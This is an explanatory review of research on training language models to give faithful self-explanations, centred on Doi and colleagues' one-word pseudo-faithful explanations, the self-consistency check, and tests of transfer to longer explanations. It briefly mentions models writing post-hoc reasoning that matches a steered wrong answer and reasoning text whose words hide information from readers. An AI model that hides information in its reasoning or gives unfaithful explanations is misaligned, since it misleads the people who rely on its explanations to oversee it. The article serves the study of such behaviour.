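# Training Language Models on Short Faithful Explanations and Testing Whether Longer Ones Improve

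## What a faithful explanation is and why its length matters

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue a passage one piece at a time. Developers train the models behind chat assistants further to follow instructions. Such a model can sort texts into categories, for instance by labeling tweets positive or negative. If asked why it chose a label, it will also produce an explanation, which researchers call a self-explanation because the same model gave the answer. Self-explanations are fairly new, and *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) points out that explanations used to come from a separate model or algorithm.

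Self-explanations read well, and people tend to find them convincing. Whether they are true of the model is another matter.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing people find it, and its faithfulness is how accurately it states what drove the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge acts on it.

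An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights appear with the right answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

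This makes it hard to train a model to explain itself faithfully. The usual method, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce target outputs, which someone has to supply. People can write target translations, but they can't write faithful explanations, because a person who writes down why a tweet is negative records their own reasons, and the model may have relied on something else. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge its explanations, they would not need the explanations. For much the same reason, nobody can provide correct explanations for the model to learn from. Knowing the right category doesn't help, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to account for the wrong answer.

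Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, therefore trained models on substitute one-word explanations that they constructed from each model's own behaviour. These explanations, which they call pseudo-faithful, are likely but not certain to be faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubted that anyone will ever find a perfectly faithful explanation. An explanation approximates what the model does, so it loses information and will be wrong for some input. They called for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of classing explanations as faithful or unfaithful. In practice, researchers often mark each explanation as pass or fail and report the share that pass. This measures how faithful a model's explanations are on a task overall, but not the degree to which any single explanation is faithful.

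### Describing a decision and causing it

A model can explain its answer before or after giving it. Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering, a practice known as chain-of-thought. The answer may depend on those steps, or the model might have given it anyway. Whether the answer depends on the steps is easily confused with whether the text describes the decision correctly. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) calls the first property causal faithfulness and the second explanatory faithfulness.

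To test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. Sometimes it stays the same. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies answers that are already determined before the model writes its reasoning. One of its hypotheses is that a model steered towards a wrong answer will write reasoning to match, either by stating false premises or by drawing a conclusion that its true premises don't support.

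An explanation can have either property without the other. One that the model writes after its answer cannot have caused the answer, but it may still describe the decision correctly. An answer may also depend on written steps from which a reader can learn very little, because the model uses words in ways that people don't. This can happen because the words' meanings have drifted or because training rewarded hiding information in them. Siegel and colleagues give another reason to measure the two properties separately. As models improve, they can solve more tasks without writing anything down first, so it becomes hard to ensure that their answers depend on the written steps.

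In the experiments of Doi and colleagues, the model answers first and explains afterwards, so its explanation can be right or wrong only as a description.

### Four ways to explain one answer

Doi and colleagues use the example tweet "I hate waking up early", which a model classifies as negative. They ask for the explanation in one of three fixed styles. A fourth possibility is free text, or ordinary prose (the free-text sentence in the table is invented).

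| Style | What the model has to do | Explanation of the answer "Negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | List the input words that mattered most to its answer | "hate" |
| Redaction | Rewrite the input with those words blanked out | "I [REDACTED] waking up early." |
| Counterfactual | Edit the input so that its own answer would change | "I love waking up early." |
| Free text | Give its reasons in ordinary sentences | "The writer is complaining about having to get up early." |

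Attribution and redaction carry the same information in different forms. The counterfactual style requires more of the model, which has to find a word that isn't in the tweet and write a sentence that contradicts its own answer.

People usually want free-text explanations from a chat assistant. Unlike a list of input words, free text can include background knowledge the model relied on, such as the fact that few people enjoy early mornings. But it is much harder to test because it has no fixed form.

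### The self-consistency check

An explanation in any of the three fixed styles implies something about how the model will answer a different input, so a researcher can check the implication by giving the model that input. Madsen and colleagues based their test on this and called it a self-consistency check.

The counterfactual style is the easiest to follow. The model has edited the tweet to "I love waking up early", which is meant to change its answer. The researcher opens a new session, pastes in the edited tweet and asks the original question again. If the model now answers "Positive", the explanation passes. The session must be new because the old conversation already contains a request for a text with the opposite sentiment, and the model might answer "Positive" for that reason alone.

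For redaction, the researcher submits the model's own redacted version, "I [REDACTED] waking up early." For attribution, the model has only listed "hate", so the researcher's software replaces that word in the tweet with [REDACTED]. Deleting the word would leave "I waking up early", and a change in the model's answer might then be due to the broken grammar.

The criterion for a pass differs between studies. Madsen and colleagues let the model answer "unknown", and an attribution or redaction passes if the model can no longer classify the text. Doi and colleagues allow only "Positive" or "Negative" for tweets, and a pass requires the answer to flip. When the only informative word is removed, their model must still pick one of the two labels. If it defaults to "Negative", then "hate" fails the check even though it was the right word. Pass rates from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

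Madsen and colleagues used their version of the check to test five models, now old, on film reviews, two kinds of reading-comprehension question, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. No style of explanation was the most faithful for every model and task. On film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful style for Llama 2, attributions for Mistral, and redactions for the larger Falcon model. The larger Llama 2 model gave faithful counterfactuals only on film reviews, and faithful attributions only on the sentence task and the simpler reading task. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

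Researchers disagree about what passing such a test proves. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests that compare outputs without looking inside the model measure only consistency. In their view, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the computation that produces the answer may have little in common with the one that produces the explanation, even when their outputs agree. Siegel and colleagues reply that the tests do reveal something about the model's real decision process. If changing part of the input changes the answer, the answer depended on that part, and one can check whether the explanation reflects this. They add that looking inside the model doesn't guarantee a correct reading either, and cite a method for reading a model's knowledge from its internal activity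 that often picked up unrelated features instead.

The reply seems right but limited. When an attribution-style explanation passes the test, that is good evidence that the listed words mattered, but weak evidence about how they mattered or whether the model used anything like its own decision when it listed them.

### Why one word can be too few

"I hate waking up early" is a convenient example because a single word does all the work. Many sentences are less obliging.

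Suppose a model classifies an invented review, "The soup was awful, truly disgusting", as negative. Blanking out either "awful" or "disgusting" leaves the other, which is enough to keep the answer negative. An explanation that names only one of these words therefore fails the check, but one that lists both can pass.

Whether the single word "awful" was a correct explanation, and the check therefore unfair, depends on what an explanation of this kind is supposed to state. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) shows that there may be no single right answer, even for a program whose rules we can read. Its toy program scores a review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The program gives the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice"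 a score of 0.7.

One way to explain the score is to give the smallest set of words that produces it, which is "nice" alone. Another is to average what each word adds across all combinations of the others, which gives its Shapley value. "Good" adds 0.6 when it stands alone and nothing when "nice" is already there, so it averages 0.3. "Nice" adds 0.7 alone and 0.1 next to "good", so it averages 0.4. The smallest set leaves "good" out, while the averages make it nearly as important as "nice". Both explanations are accurate, but they answer different questions, and someone who asks for "the most important word" could mean either one.

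Redundancy also occurs in real output. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a film review that complains about the film's American setting and its hero's accent, and calls the film awful and the worst the reviewer had seen in a long time. The larger Llama 2 model classified the review as negative. When asked for the words without which the sentiment would be impossible to determine, it listed "awful" and "worst". The explanation failed because the model still answered "Negative" with both words blanked out, presumably because the remaining complaints were enough to indicate the sentiment.

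Words that work only in combination cause a different problem. Suppose a model classifies another invented review, "The hotel was not bad", as positive. If "not" is blanked out, the review becomes "The hotel was ___ bad", which the model will probably classify as negative. If "bad" is blanked out, it becomes "The hotel was not ___", which could well come out negative too. A one-word explanation can therefore pass the check with either word, but only the pair explains the answer, because "bad" alone counts against the hotel and "not" alone expresses no opinion of it. A reader who learns that the model answered "Positive" because of "bad" has learned something true, but will guess wrong about the next review that contains the word.

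Tests that erase words and check how the answer changes commonly rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption explicitly but don't endorse it. It fails for "not bad" and for the pair of words in the soup review.

### More words, and the trouble they bring

Letting the model use as many words as it needs is the obvious remedy, but it makes the check too easy. A model can pass by blanking out the entire tweet, which leaves nothing to classify. Madsen and colleagues saw this possibility, called the result faithful but not very useful, and reported that their models didn't do it. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) still count the lack of a word limit as a flaw in both the attribution and redaction tests. The flaw becomes more serious once somebody trains a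 model to do well on such a test. Similarly, a prose explanation can mention everything that mattered by repeating the whole input.

Researchers disagree about how much an explanation should include. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) strictly requires a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. A one-word explanation can't meet that standard when two words drove the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) treats explanations in ordinary language as compressed accounts, so a missing factor may show that an explanation is incomplete without making it unfaithful. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) offers a working definition that is perhaps the most useful for comparing lengths. It says a faithful model's explanations often cite what had a large effect on the answer and seldom cite what had a negligible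 one. Padding therefore counts against a model under this definition, but not in a check that measures only whether the answer changed.

Teaching a model to name the one word that mattered most might also make its longer explanations more faithful, if making a good list means using the same skill several times. But it might not help with the soup review, where no single word changes the answer and the model has to find two that do so together.

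Testing whether longer explanations improve requires a score that compares explanations of different lengths fairly. Otherwise, the trained model's pass rate can rise just because it lists more words than before, even if it is no better at telling which words matter. Researchers have not agreed on such a score. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) notes that the field has produced many measures of faithfulness but no unified framework for evaluating them.

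## Building one-word explanations and training on them

Nobody can write faithful explanations for a model to copy, so Doi and colleagues built their training data by running the model to test which words its answer depends on. They blanked out the words of a text one at a time, found the word whose absence weakened the model's answer most, and turned that word into an explanation. They did this for two versions of a chat model called Tulu-2, with 7 billion and 13 billion adjustable numbers (7B and 13B).

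### Finding the most influential word

A model that labels a tweet "Negative" also assigns that label a probability, which shows how close the decision was. Call the text x and the model's answer ŷ. The influence of a word w is the amount of probability that the answer loses when [REDACTED] takes the word's place:

$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

Here p(ŷ | x) is the probability of the answer given the full text, and x₋w is the text with w blanked out. Doi and colleagues computed this score for every word and took the word with the highest score.

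With invented probabilities, the calculation for "I hate waking up early" looks like this:

| Word blanked out | Probability of "Negative" | Influence of the word |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.92 | |
| I | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| hate | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| waking | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| up | 0.93 | −0.01 |
| early | 0.81 | 0.11 |

"Hate" has by far the highest influence. Without it, the probability of "Negative" drops below one half and the model's answer switches to "Positive", so an explanation that names "hate" passes the self-consistency check. Without "up", the probability of "Negative" rises slightly, so that word's influence is below zero.

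Some word always has the most influence, even when removing any one word would leave the answer unchanged. Suppose the model gives "Negative" a probability of 0.97 for the full soup review, "The soup was awful, truly disgusting", 0.94 without "awful" and 0.91 without "disgusting". "Disgusting" has the largest influence, 0.06, so it becomes the training explanation, although the model would still answer "Negative" without it.

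The method needs only the label probabilities, but it takes one run of the model per word. The tweets average 13 words, so 50,000 of them need roughly 700,000 runs. Doi and colleagues used about 21 GPU hours to build the data for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one. Others have used word-level scores to train whole explanations, as in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025).

### Turning one word into three kinds of explanation

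For attribution, the training explanation is the most influential word, and for redaction it is the text with that word blanked out. Both explanations come directly from the measurement.

The counterfactual style also needs a replacement word, which the measurement doesn't provide. Doi and colleagues showed the model the blanked-out text and asked for exactly one word that would make the completed text very likely to receive the label the model had ranked second. For this tweet the second label is "Positive", and the model might answer "love". They told the model not to answer with the label itself and filtered out any answers that did, because a sentence like "I positive waking up early" may well change the label without explaining anything.

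In a counterfactual training explanation, a measurement determines which word to replace, but the model generates the replacement. Doi and colleagues did not require the edited text to flip the answer before they trained on it, so the replacement is partly a guess.

Afterwards, they ran the self-consistency check on a sample of 1,000 constructed explanations of tweets and compared them with the untrained models' own explanations. The table shows the share that passed.

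| Style | 7B, model's own | 7B, constructed | 13B, model's own | 13B, constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.124 | 0.342 | 0.134 | 0.304 |
| Redaction | 0.124 | 0.342 | 0.090 | 0.304 |
| Counterfactual | 0.186 | 0.331 | 0.335 | 0.435 |

The constructed explanations did better in every comparison, and for attribution with the 7B model they passed almost three times as often. Constructed attributions and redactions have identical scores because the check uses the same blanked-out text for both.

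Even so, about two thirds of the constructed attributions failed. Most of these failures come from the one-word limit, not a bad choice of word, as the arithmetic below shows, so "pseudo-faithful" is a fairer name for them than it might seem.

### The training

The Tulu-2 models are based on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so they are old and fairly weak by 2026 standards. Doi and colleagues chose them because the data used to train them to follow instructions is public. They mixed examples from that data into the new training to limit catastrophic forgetting, where training on a narrow new task makes a model forget what it knew. The method therefore only suits models whose developers have published such data.

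They used three classification tasks:

- Sentiment140 consists of tweets, which the model labels positive or negative.
- SNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the model says whether the first implies the second. "A fisherman using a cellphone on a boat" does not imply "A fisherman is sleeping on his boat", and here the right answer is "No". The third option is "Maybe". Explanations concern only the words of the first sentence.
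- AGNews consists of news headlines, such as "Next space station crew to launch", which the model sorts into world news, sport, business and technology.

Each training example is a short conversation. The user asks the model to label a text, and the model's own answer follows, whether right or wrong. The user then asks for an explanation, and the conversation ends with the constructed one. Training penalises the model only for errors in the explanation (the loss covers only those words), so it doesn't directly reward the model for changing its label.

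Doi and colleagues trained a separate model for each task and style, on about 50,000 constructed explanations mixed with 10,000 of the original instruction examples. They made one pass through the data using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to some of them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two much thinner matrices, so training adjusts far fewer numbers. The thin matrices had an inner dimension of 64, and the corrections applied to the attention layers, where the model relates the words of a text to one another.

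The control models were other copies trained on the correct labels for the same tasks, without explanations. If these copies also explained themselves better, the gain would come from extra practice at the task.

### Results with one word

The test used about 5,000 new texts per task and the same one-word limit as training. Each score is the share of explanations that passed the self-consistency check, excluding those that broke the format or the word limit.

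| Style and task | 7B, untrained | 7B, trained on labels | 7B, trained on explanations | 13B, untrained | 13B, trained on labels | 13B, trained on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, tweets | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.300 | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.255 |
| Attribution, sentence pairs | 0.199 | 0.161 | 0.457 | 0.177 | 0.182 | 0.299 |
| Attribution, headlines | 0.248 | 0.127 | 0.199 | 0.185 | 0.099 | 0.281 |
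| Redaction, tweets | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.271 | 0.110 | 0.080 | 0.204 |
| Redaction, sentence pairs | 0.244 | 0.282 | 0.355 | 0.317 | 0.335 | 0.306 |
| Redaction, headlines | 0.237 | 0.136 | 0.323 | 0.149 | 0.077 | 0.265 |
| Counterfactual, tweets | 0.173 | 0.129 | 0.241 | 0.303 | 0.270 | 0.595 |
| Counterfactual, sentence pairs | 0.076 | 0.079 | 0.170 | 0.243 | 0.216 | 0.192 |
| Counterfactual, headlines | 0.087 | 0.035 | 0.249 | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.417 |

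Training on explanations raised the score in 15 of 18 settings. The 7B model's attribution score on tweets, for example, rose from 0.120 to 0.300. Attribution gives the cleanest comparison because it is the only one of the three styles in which the untrained models already followed the format most of the time.

The score fell in three settings: from 0.248 to 0.199 for attribution by the 7B model on headlines, from 0.243 to 0.192 for counterfactuals by the 13B model on sentence pairs, and from 0.317 to 0.306 for redaction by the 13B model on sentence pairs. The last drop is so small that it could easily be due to which texts were in the test, but the other two are harder to explain that way. Doi and colleagues ran each experiment once, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary between training runs.

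The control copies became much better at the tasks, with about 90% of their labels correct, but their explanations mostly stayed the same or got worse. On tweets, attribution barely changed (0.120 to 0.126 for the 7B model), and on headlines it roughly halved for both models. Practice at labeling therefore doesn't explain the gains. Attribution may have dropped on headlines because blanking out one word has less effect on a more confident classifier. In that case, fewer explanations can pass, however well the model chooses its words.

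That possibility matters for the explanation-trained models too, because their answers also changed. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but some of their figures are hard to reconcile with that. After attribution training, the 7B model's accuracy on headlines fell from 0.750 to 0.532, and the 13B model's fell from 0.815 to 0.597, so at least a fifth of each model's answers must have changed. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't explain why the 7B model's explanations of headlines became less faithful, because the 13B model lost just as much accuracy and its explanations improved.

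A more general difficulty is that the constructed explanations describe the model before training, while the test applies to the model after training. If training changes which words an answer depends on, an explanation that was right when Doi and colleagues built it may no longer be right. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that, in faithfulness training generally, correct explanations depend on a particular model's decisions, so researchers cannot compute them once and reuse them for other models or later steps of training. Doi and colleagues computed theirs only once, and recomputing them partway through training would show how much this matters.

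### The most that one word can score

On many tweets, no single word can change the answer, so every one-word attribution fails. The pass rate of 0.300 after training therefore understates how often the model names the right word when one exists.

For tweets, the scores of the constructed explanations show roughly how many such cases there are. Doi and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formula. The probabilities of the two labels add up to 1, so the model answers ŷ when p(ŷ | x) is above one half, and blanking out a word w flips the answer when p(ŷ | x₋w) falls below one half. The first term in the influence formula, p(ŷ | x), is the same for every word in a tweet, so the word with the highest influence is the one whose removal leaves the lowest p(ŷ | x₋w). If removing that word doesn't flip the answer, removing any other single word won't either.

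The pass rate of the constructed attributions is therefore also the share of tweets on which any one-word attribution can pass, so the highest possible scores are about 0.34 for the 7B model and 0.30 for the 13B model. The trained models' scores of 0.300 and 0.255 are close to these maximums. On tweets where changing one word could flip the model's answer, the 7B model named such a word about 36% of the time before training and about 88% after. For the 13B model, the share rose from about 44% to 84%.

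These percentages are estimates, and they rest on assumptions that could fail:

- The ceilings come from 1,000 tweets in the training data and the trained models' scores from 5,000 other tweets. With a sample of 1,000, each ceiling is uncertain by about 0.03 in either direction.
- The ceilings belong to the untrained models. If training made a model's answers easier to flip, its ceiling rose, and some of the improvement in its score may have nothing to do with choosing better words. If training made the answers harder to flip, the model is even closer to its ceiling than it seems.
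- The argument assumes that the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" add up to 1. A language model also gives some probability to other words, such as "Neutral". Suppose blanking out one word leaves "Negative" at 0.40 and "Positive" at 0.30, while blanking out another leaves them at 0.45 and 0.50. The first word has more influence, but only the second flips the answer. If Doi and colleagues did not rescale the probabilities to the two labels, the true ceilings could be somewhat higher.

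Blanking out each word of the 5,000 test tweets and running the trained model on the results would remove the second uncertainty. This would take only about a tenth as many runs as making the training explanations for the tweets.

Redaction has the same ceiling because it removes a word in the same way. The trained models scored 0.271 and 0.204 on redaction, somewhat further below the ceiling than on attribution.

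The argument doesn't extend to sentence pairs or headlines, which have more than two labels. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to a sentence pair with probability 0.60. Blanking out one word lowers "Yes" to 0.36 and leaves the other two labels at 0.32 each, so the answer is still "Yes". Blanking out another word lowers "Yes" only to 0.42 but raises "No" to 0.50, so the answer changes. The first word has more influence, but only the second would pass the check. Doi and colleagues also report the quality of their constructed explanations only for tweets, so their figures don't show how close the 7B model's attribution score on sentence pairs, 0.457, comes to the best possible.

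Because of the ceiling, the check also gives the model no credit on roughly two thirds of the tweets even if it learns to name the most influential word, as its training explanations do. Counting how often the trained model names that word would show more fully what it learned.

### Why edits can score higher

A counterfactual can replace a word with opposite evidence, whereas blanking the word out only removes evidence. Doi and colleagues use the tweet "my room walls are boring" as an example. Given "my room walls are [REDACTED]", a model has little evidence and may still answer "Negative", but it will probably classify "my room walls are exciting" as positive. The one-word counterfactual prompt also lets the model add a word, such as "not".

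A trained model can score higher than the constructed counterfactuals it learned from, because each one tries only a single replacement for a single word, and if it fails, a different word might have worked. On tweets, the trained 13B model scored 0.595, compared with 0.435 for its training explanations. It may have found better replacements than the ones in its training data, or its answers may have become easier to flip. The 7B model scored only 0.241, compared with 0.331 for its training explanations.

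For some texts, no one-word edit will reverse the meaning. For example, "The soup was great, truly disgusting" is still a negative review. But finding the true limit of one-word edits would require trying every word in the vocabulary at every position, which is far more work than blanking out 13 words.

Without the one-word limit, larger models can usually find an edit that changes their answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to change their own answers by making small edits to film reviews and sentence pairs. The largest Llama model succeeded on 82% to 96% of the reviews, depending on the prompt, and the smallest on 3% to 6%. Success rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. A large model's low counterfactual score is therefore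 more likely to result from the word limit or a poor choice of edit than from a text where no edit would change the answer.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that loosely resembles the way Doi and colleagues built their counterfactuals. The model first listed the words it judged to be behind its answer and then edited only those, whereas Doi and colleagues measured which word mattered. The prompt helped some models and hurt others. On film reviews, the largest Qwen model's success rate fell from 94% to 83%, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rose from 80% to 94%.

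Asking a model for the smallest possible edit can make the task much harder. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models changed their own predictions about people's incomes 97% of the time on average when they could edit freely, but only 36% of the time when they had to make the smallest change that worked. More capable models did not do clearly better. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal edits, and their larger models still usually succeeded, so this requirement alone doesn't explain the drop. The task may also matter, since changing "dull" to "engaging" in a film review is probably easier than judging the smallest change that will alter a prediction about someone's income.

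### Related training on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Doi and colleagues' experiment on newer models. The closest work trains newer models to report whether one known piece of the input, such as a hint, changed their answer. These reports are easier to label than explanations for a whole tweet, because there is only one piece of the input to remove.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, what the new answer would be. It got both parts right 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% afterwards. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 58.1% when trained to make the same predictions about Qwen. Another model could thus learn much of what the explanations required, but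 Qwen had an advantage in explaining itself.

Doi and colleagues don't make such a comparison. Their 13B model's passing attributions on tweets are most often words like "not", "no", "good" and "hate", which another model might well have picked too. The model may only have become better at spotting words that usually carry sentiment, although its explanations could still be correct.

Li and colleagues also avoided the problem of outdated labels by keeping a fixed copy of the original model and testing how well the trained model predicted that copy's behaviour. The drawback is that the trained model is not quite the same as the model it explains.

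In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) came closer to what a user would see. They trained models to end each answer with a line naming the outside information it relied on, such as a suggestion from the user, or "none". To label a suggestion, they asked the same question four times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four tries without the suggestion. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, or had never followed the suggestion. They dropped the cases in between. Like Doi and colleagues, they based the label on whether the answer changed when something was removed, but the repeated tries make the label less dependent on a single run.

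Letting the model answer "none" removes the difficulty behind the one-word ceiling. When no word would change its answer, a model trained by Zhou and colleagues can correctly answer "none", but Doi and colleagues' model must still name a word.

For Qwen3-8B, the average of its accuracy on influential and non-influential information rose from 0.49 to 0.86, where guessing gives 0.50. Zhou and colleagues also trained a copy on the same closing lines shuffled between examples, so that it learned the format without the correct labels, and this copy stayed at chance. This control provides stronger evidence than one trained on task labels, which is not trained to write explanations. However, models trained only on explanations about users' suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of other sources, such as retrieved passages and search results.

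## Testing whether the gain carries over to more words

After the one-word training, Doi and colleagues tested the same models with no word limit and no further training. They ran this test only on tweets, because that was the task where training had helped in all three styles. The results therefore come from the most favourable of the three tasks.

### How the prompts changed

The test changed the attribution prompt from "List the single most important word" to "List all and only the most important words". The trained models also had to use an unfamiliar answer format. In training, they wrote their word after "Answer:", but now they had to return a list in JSON, a structured format that software can read.

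The change to the redaction prompt is less obvious. In the one-word version, the model has to blank out the word that matters most "for determining the sentiment". The multi-word version has only "the most important words in the text", so the model has to infer from the earlier question that the words should matter for the sentiment.

For counterfactuals, the new instruction told the models to change "all and only the words necessary" to flip the answer, without setting a number. But in the same prompt, the placeholder for the edited tweet reads "text with exactly two words edited". This may be left over from an earlier version with fixed word counts. If Doi and colleagues used the prompt as printed, the models had contradictory instructions, and the counterfactual scores may partly reflect how well the models make two-word edits.

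### Scores with any number of words

The table shows the share of explanations that passed the self-consistency check.

| Style | Model | Untrained | Trained on one word | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 7B | 0.216 | 0.451 | +0.235 |
| Attribution | 13B | 0.234 | 0.435 | +0.201 |
| Redaction | 7B | 0.074 | 0.154 | +0.080 |
| Redaction | 13B | 0.125 | 0.174 | +0.049 |
| Counterfactual | 7B | 0.246 | 0.231 | −0.015 |
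| Counterfactual | 13B | 0.345 | 0.497 | +0.152 |

Attribution scores about doubled, rising more than in the one-word test, where the gains were 0.180 and 0.115. They are also well above the estimated one-word ceilings of 0.34 and 0.30. Unless training made the models' answers easier to flip, the trained models must be passing the test on some tweets where no single word is enough. This is the hoped-for result, although a model can also achieve it by listing many words.

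The redaction scores rose from a very low base. Oddly, both trained models did worse when they could redact any number of words than when they could redact only one (0.154 against 0.271 for the 7B model, and 0.174 against 0.204 for the 13B model). Blanking out more words should, if anything, make the answer easier to change. The vaguer prompt may explain the lower scores, since a model that blanks out the "important" words of a tweet might remove its topic and leave its mood intact.

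On counterfactuals, the 13B model kept about half of the 0.292 it gained on the one-word test. The 7B model's small drop could easily be due to chance. Both untrained models scored higher than on the one-word test, while both trained models scored lower, so training on one-word edits may be of limited use when the task requires larger ones.

### The breakdown by number of words

To compare explanations of the same length, Doi and colleagues grouped them by how many words each one listed, blanked out or edited, from one to five, and compared the trained and untrained models within each group. The trained models did consistently better across the groups only in the attribution style.

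Doi and colleagues conclude that the transfer to more words "may emerge exclusively in the attribution style". In the abstract, however, they report "signs of generalization to the multi-word settings and to unseen tasks" without mentioning that this may depend on the style. Five of the six overall scores rose, so the abstract isn't wrong, but someone who reads only the abstract would expect more than the breakdown supports.

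### Transfer to other tasks

If the training teaches a general skill of finding what drove an answer, it should also help on tasks the model never practised explaining. Doi and colleagues tested this with the 13B model and one-word explanations. Attribution training on tweets raised the attribution score by 0.072 on sentence pairs and by 0.044 on headlines. Training directly on those tasks raised it by 0.122 and 0.096, so training on tweets achieved about 60% of the direct-training gain on sentence pairs and a little under half on headlines. Nearly all of these explanations followed the format, so this is some of the cleanest evidence for transfer in the study.

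Redaction and counterfactual training did not carry over reliably to new tasks, probably because these styles also require the model to write something. Training on turning gloomy tweets into cheerful ones gives a model no practice at turning a sports headline into a business one, even if it can identify which word to replace.

### Transfer to other styles

Madsen and colleagues proposed a stricter test of whether a model can explain itself, which is to train it on counterfactuals alone and check whether its attributions and redactions improve too. If they did, that would be some reason to trust the model's explanations in general, including prose that the self-consistency check cannot score.

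Doi and colleagues ran this kind of test on the 13B model for every pair of styles, again with one word. They report that scores improved even when the training and test styles differed, and call the transfer consistent. The model trained to name words in tweets also scored higher than the untrained model at blanking words out and at editing them.

Some of these scores are limited by how few explanations they are based on. Each test began with about 5,000 texts, and the table shows how many explanations were left after Doi and colleagues excluded those that broke the format or the word limit.

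| Training style → test style | Tweets | Sentence pairs | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution → redaction | 175 | 1,382 | 1 |
| Attribution → counterfactual | 1,069 | 783 | 622 |
| Redaction → attribution | 3,293 | 3,371 | 4,776 |
| Redaction → counterfactual | 96 | 410 | 30 |
| Counterfactual → attribution | 4,793 | 4,266 | 4,683 |
| Counterfactual → redaction | 617 | 46 | 1 |

Four of the 18 scores come from fewer than 50 explanations, and Doi and colleagues flag them. Two of these come from a single explanation, so they can only be 0 or 1. The 175 redactions of tweets are also limited evidence. The untrained model produced 1,291 usable redactions, so attribution training made the model much worse at following the redaction instructions, perhaps because it kept replying with a single word. The remaining tweets may not be typical.

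The tests with attribution as the new style are more trustworthy because each has thousands of usable explanations. Of these, the test that moves from counterfactual to attribution is more informative, because a model trained on counterfactuals has only seen the edited tweet and has to work out that it should list the word it would have replaced. A model that can blank out "hate" only has to change the format to name it.

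### Longer lists and larger edits

The rise in multi-word attribution is the main result to explain. The models may have become better at telling which words matter, as hoped, but longer lists could produce the same rise.

The trained models seem to have often listed more than one word, since they scored above the one-word ceiling, though training on 50,000 single words might have been expected to shorten their lists. Doi and colleagues don't report the average length.

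The gain on attribution held up in the breakdown by word count, but this is only a partial control. Each model determines how many words it lists, so the trained and untrained models' two-word lists concern different tweets. The trained model might look better only because it listed two words for tweets that were easy to flip. A better control would be to ask both models for exactly two words on the same tweets.

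Another control would detect padding directly by restoring the blanked-out words one at a time after a list passes. Suppose the model lists "awful", "disgusting" and "soup" for the review "The soup was awful, truly disgusting", and its answer flips when all three are blanked out. Restoring "awful" or "disgusting" should bring the answer back to "Negative", which would show that both words were needed. Restoring "soup" probably changes nothing, which would show that it was padding.

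The same worry applies to edits. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* found that when models can edit freely, they change far more than is needed to flip their answer. Such edits reveal little about where the answer would flip. Some of the 13B model's gain on counterfactuals could therefore come from larger edits. Undoing the changed words one at a time would show how many were necessary.

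### Better format-following

Training also taught the models to follow format instructions. The score leaves out explanations that break these instructions, so following them more often doesn't raise the score directly. But it changes which tweets are counted, and those tweets may be easier or harder than the rest.

In the one-word test on tweets, the untrained 7B model gave 4,600 usable attribution answers, compared with 4,952 after training, so the two attribution scores can differ only slightly in which tweets they cover. For redaction, the model gave 886 usable answers before training and 4,706 after, so the two scores describe largely different sets of tweets.

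The natural control is to train a copy of the model on the same tweets, pairing each tweet with a random word from it. This copy would learn to answer with one word from the text without learning which word matters. Zhou and colleagues used a similar control when they shuffled their closing lines between examples. If the copy also improved in the multi-word test, better knowledge of the important words could not fully explain the gain.

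### Answers that flip more easily

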